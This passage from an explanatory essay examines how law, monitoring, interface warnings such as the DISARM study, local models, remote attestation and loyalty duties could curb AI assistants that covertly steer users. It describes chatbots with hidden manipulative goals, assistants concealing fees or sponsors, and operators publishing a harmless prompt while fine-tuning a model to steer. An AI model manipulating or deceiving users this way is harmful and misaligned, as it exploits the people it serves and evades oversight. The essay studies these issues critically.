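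The hardest condition to meet is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities are supposed to consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the victims are, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on each individual must still be significant. The missing pension fees could well qualify, since they might cost one customer £116,000. A secretly sponsored e-book for $7.40 almost certainly would not, even if a million people bought one. It is hard to say what harm a slanted answer about the minimum wage would do to the reader.

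The guidelines also leave room for "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as presenting information in a way that may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but explains what the system is for and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that such a system should operate transparently and support free and informed consent. An assistant with a secret sponsor fails this test, but that doesn't make it illegal unless there is also significant harm. Ordinary advertising that obeys other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation, according to *Recital 29* of the Act. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

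The ban also doesn't directly cover changes to people's opinions. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft for protecting only behaviour. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later, when the link would be hard to prove. They proposed banning the distortion of preferences as well, but the final text still refers only to behaviour. If an assistant gradually turned someone against a minimum wage and they voted accordingly two years later, a regulator would have to trace the vote to the assistant and show that the vote caused significant harm.

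The proposal would be hard to apply, because teachers, newspapers and friends also change people's preferences. A regulator would need to decide which changes were distortions, and few people would trust a government to do that on political questions.

### What already applies

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI Act as not yet in force. This is wrong, although some of its rules don't apply yet. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, some of which changed with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026):

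| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, including systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban on manipulation since August 2025. About a year after the ban began to apply, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, and that responsibility was divided among many national bodies.

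The 2026 regulation moves some of that responsibility to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office alone now supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Gemini. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority normally supervises a shop that builds an assistant on someone else's model.

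The AI Office can demand access to a system and explanations of how it works, order a company to keep documents, and inspect its premises in the EU. It can bring in outside experts and fine a company for every day it refuses to cooperate. These powers would give auditors most of what they lack when they can only question a chatbot. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and the office can then use these powers. But people who don't notice that an assistant is steering them won't complain, so the office will probably have to rely on researchers, rival companies and employees for most of its leads.

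### Why subtle tilts may escape EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues review the AI Act's other rules and conclude that none clearly covers the tilts they measured in rewritten posts. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested their models, but it is unclear whether they have to test for political tilts. Developers of the largest models, trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess "systemic risks" such as large-scale disinformation. A rewritten post slightly more favourable to gun control is neither false nor illegal, so it probably doesn't count as such a risk.

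The rules on elections apply only to systems intended to influence votes, and a button for improving posts isn't intended to do that. The duty to disclose AI-generated text covers text published to inform people about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The researchers don't discuss Article 5, but it requires significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover these tilts either.

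The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, looks more promising. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on freedom of expression, public debate and elections. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties apply to a chatbot on its own website only if it counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission has designated it as one of the largest. But "Explain this post" is part of X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

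Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased rewriting as a systemic risk, because nobody has yet shown that it affects rights or elections. They may be too pessimistic, because the law asks platforms to assess foreseeable effects as well as proven ones. A feature that backs one side on abortion more often than the other could foreseeably affect public debate. A regulator could at least ask X whether it had tested the line about "based insights" before using it. But a duty to assess a risk is much weaker than a ban on biased rewriting, and a platform could write a report that finds the risk acceptable.

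The law gives researchers access to platforms' internal data for studying systemic risks, but a platform can deny that small tilts are such a risk. Researchers need that same data to find out whether small tilts change public opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that the platforms have all dropped a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for sharing data with researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

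### Consumer law in the EU and the United States

Consumer law has a much lower threshold than Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices requires a regulator to show only that a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's decision about a purchase. Nobody has to prove significant harm, so the secretly sponsored e-book is a far better case under this directive than under the AI Act. The average-consumer standard is awkward to apply, though, when an assistant writes a different pitch for each person.

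The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the company meant to. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, apply this to recommendations. An endorser's connection with the seller, such as payment, must be disclosed clearly if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the recommendation.

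A chatbot may not count as an endorser, but the general ban doesn't depend on that. It would probably be illegal in both the US and Europe for an assistant to promote a book for money while telling the customer that it has no favourites.

However, disclosure may not protect shoppers much. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the shoppers still chose a sponsored book when the shop labelled it as sponsored. A shop could therefore obey the disclosure rules and keep most of its influence. To reduce that influence further, a regulator would have to restrict what the assistant may say on a sponsor's behalf, for example by requiring it to describe sponsored and unsponsored products in the same neutral way.

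These rules concern commerce, so they wouldn't apply to an assistant that leans against a minimum wage without selling anything. In the United States, the First Amendment would also make it hard for the government to order an operator to be politically neutral. This limit is a good one, because a government that could define the neutral answer about abortion could also use that power to steer people.

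### Published prompts and independent monitoring

Operators can let outsiders check their systems before any law requires it. X published the instructions for "Explain this post", which let Tsirtsis and colleagues trace the feature's tilt on abortion to one line. That line doesn't mention abortion, so they also had to rerun the model without it, which they could do only because xAI sells access to the model.

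Publishing the system prompt makes blatantly manipulative instructions riskier for the operator, since any journalist can read them. But users can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, or that the operator doesn't add other instructions for particular users or topics. The prompt also doesn't show what the developer trained into the model, so an operator that wanted to steer users while appearing open could publish a harmless prompt and fine-tune the model to steer them.

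Independent monitors could catch some of this by asking the same questions every week and keeping the answers, as in Kröger and Barkett's test for changes. They would need to test the public apps as well as the programming interfaces. Volunteers could donate answers from their own accounts, which would also reveal differences between users. No individual user could afford to do all this, but a consumer organisation could. It still couldn't easily detect a bias that was already there when monitoring began, and it would need money from someone other than the companies it monitors. The audits under the Digital Services Act are weak on this point because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

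### Competition and reputation

A company that steers its users risks losing them if they find out, because they can easily switch to a rival. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says it puts users' trust ahead of advertising revenue. The argument applies well to steering that is easy to notice. People noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours, and xAI had to explain what had happened.

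How much this deters a company depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose a hidden tilt earns an operator $50 million a year, and exposure would cost it $1 billion in lost business. The tilt is unprofitable only if the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent a year. Subtle promotion in the bookshop led to hardly more reports of bias than neutral descriptions did, and an operator could easily dismiss such complaints.

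Competition can even reward steering. Customers who can't tell an honest assistant from a slanted one have no reason to pay more for the honest one, and sponsors' money lets the slanted one's provider charge less. Shoppers in the experiment were just as satisfied with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one, and people in other studies preferred models that flattered them.

Rivals are better placed than customers to expose a tilt, because they can afford to collect thousands of answers and would gain from the publicity. The German company Aleph Alpha did something similar when it tested Chinese models for censorship. Employees could also expose a secret scheme, since somebody has to write the instruction or prepare the training data. Reputation therefore probably deters large, deliberate schemes that many people know about. It is much less effective against a small, accidental tilt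 that the company has no reason to investigate.

### Asking a rival model

Users who don't want to rely on regulators or reputation can take some control themselves. The easiest way is to ask another company's model as well, which takes a minute or two. They then no longer depend on one operator's hidden incentives. If a bank tells its chatbot to leave out the fees, for example, that instruction doesn't affect a chatbot the bank doesn't run.

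A second opinion from a rival model is most useful when the question is specific. "Is this a good fund?" may get another vague recommendation, while "What does this fund charge, and what would a cheaper one cost me over 30 years?" covers exactly what the bank left out, and the user can check the answer against the fund's documents. A second opinion on the minimum wage is less useful, because models from different developers share many leanings and no document settles the matter. The rival may also have its own sponsors.

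### A tool that flags manipulation

Another approach is to warn users during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM and tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging users towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window and the rest used DISARM.

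After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each suspect reply, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary showed how many replies had used such tactics.

People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. The difference was about 12 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.9 to 16.3 after allowing for the topic. DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. DISARM worked much better than general warnings about slanted writing assistants, perhaps because it pointed to particular phrases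 and named a motive. Everyone in the DISARM group had the whole interface, so the study doesn't show which part helped.

DISARM worked so well partly because it had information that no ordinary user could get. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden goal to use, and DISARM displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with agreement between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator that secretly steers its users won't reveal the plan, so a real version of the tool would have to rely on the text, with all the limits of black-box tests.

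Three other features of the experiment may have made DISARM look better than it would be in practice:

- The researchers had told the chatbot to back off when users resisted. If the warnings led people to push back, the chatbot may then have put less pressure on them, which a real operator's model might not do.
- People who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.
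- Nobody used DISARM with an honest chatbot. A tool that often flagged good advice could make people reject it, and this study can't measure that cost.

A tool that highlights suspicious phrases also can't highlight an omission. It could mark an appeal to fear in a pension pitch, but it couldn't flag that the pitch leaves out fees unless it had information about them from another source.

Even with the warnings, people showed little resistance in their messages. They carried on without any pushback in 40.5 per cent of them, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Those who went along more often also moved further towards its goal, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start. DISARM removes one obstacle, users' failure to notice the influence, but somebody still has to detect it reliably.

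### Running a model at home

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer becomes its operator. Nobody else can edit the system prompt, add a sponsor or replace the model. The user can keep the same file for years and test it as often as they like. If a home computer generates 40 tokens a second and each answer has 300 tokens, 9,800 answers take about 20 hours. In a public app, they would take eight days at the rate Wang, Baumann and colleagues used.

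Running a model privately doesn't remove leanings that its developer trained into it. DeepSeek's models keep some of their political censorship when people run them this way, and Pradhan and colleagues found undisclosed positions in open-weight models. The user may not have a neutral version for comparison, so 20 hours of answers could show how a new system prompt changes the model but not whether the original was fair. Someone else may also have altered the file before the user downloaded it. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, can show that the file matches the developer's published version, but not that the published version is unbiased.

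How much quality the user loses depends on their hardware. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, more than most home computers can handle. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card, but the compression makes the answers somewhat worse. An ordinary laptop can run a model with 8 billion parameters, but models that small store less information and make more mistakes than the leading ones.

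Small models aren't necessarily more neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B, which people can run at home, to preserve the meaning of Twitter posts, but it tilted the posts on every topic they gave it. Models from different developers had largely similar biases, so a user who switched to Gemma to escape OpenAI's influence would probably still get tilted posts.

The effort of running their own model will put most people off. They have to choose a model, install it and decide when to replace it. For recent news or prices they also have to connect it to a search engine, and whoever runs the search engine can influence the answers by choosing what the model reads. Running a model at home makes most sense for someone with technical skills who mainly wants to summarise or rewrite their own documents, because they can check the result against the original.

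### Servers that prove what they run

A user can avoid the hardware problem by renting a larger model on a server that proves which software it is running. The method is called remote attestation and works roughly like this:

1. The operator publishes its software, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, in a public log that it can't secretly change.
2. When the server starts, a special chip computes the fingerprint of the software the server has actually loaded, and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
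3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. It sends the question only if they match.

Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple uses it to protect users' privacy, but an operator could include the model's weights, system prompt and filters in the fingerprint to prove that it hadn't changed them. Auditors could then confirm that the public uses the version they tested, which nobody can do for most chatbots today.

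The proof shows which software is running, not whether it is fair. If the operator publishes only a fingerprint and keeps the model secret, users know that the model hasn't changed but not what is in it. Any bias in the weights remains, and search results, which change all the time, can still influence the answers. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secret keys from these chips by tampering with the hardware, and an operator has physical access to its own servers.

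Attestation takes much less effort than running a model at home, because the user's device does the checking automatically, and the model can be as large as the operator is willing to host. But the operator has to offer attestation, and an operator that wants to steer its users has little reason to do so. A law could require it for the most widely used assistants. That would be easier to enforce than a rule against bias, because checking a fingerprint gives a clear yes or no.

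### An agent that must be loyal

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, 2025) warns that if the big platforms control the agents that shop or negotiate for people, those agents would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. The paper argues for "agent advocates", which users control and which protect users' choices. To support them, it calls for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out independent agents. Those rules matter a great deal, because even a shopping agent that the user controls is of little use if the large shops block it.

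The law could go further and give whoever runs an agent a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The company would have to act in the user's interest and either avoid conflicts of interest or get the user's informed consent to them. The bank would break this duty if its assistant hid the fees to sell the bank's own fund, whether or not the customer suffered significant harm. A company that told its agent only to increase sales couldn't excuse itself by saying it never asked for deception, because it would already have had a duty to serve the customer.

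Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. The objection is strongest when a company earns its money from advertising. It is weaker when users pay for the agent directly, since the company then earns money by serving them, but people who can't afford a subscription would be left with agents funded by advertising.

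A duty of loyalty also doesn't make disloyalty visible. A client can sometimes catch a dishonest lawyer by reading the contract, but the user of a shopping agent doesn't see the offers it rejected. The law could require the company to keep a record of those offers and of any payments from sellers, so that a court or auditor could check them later. This would work for flights, because the record would show any cheaper seat the agent passed over. It would help much less with a question about the minimum wage, because loyalty to the user doesn't determine which answer is fair.
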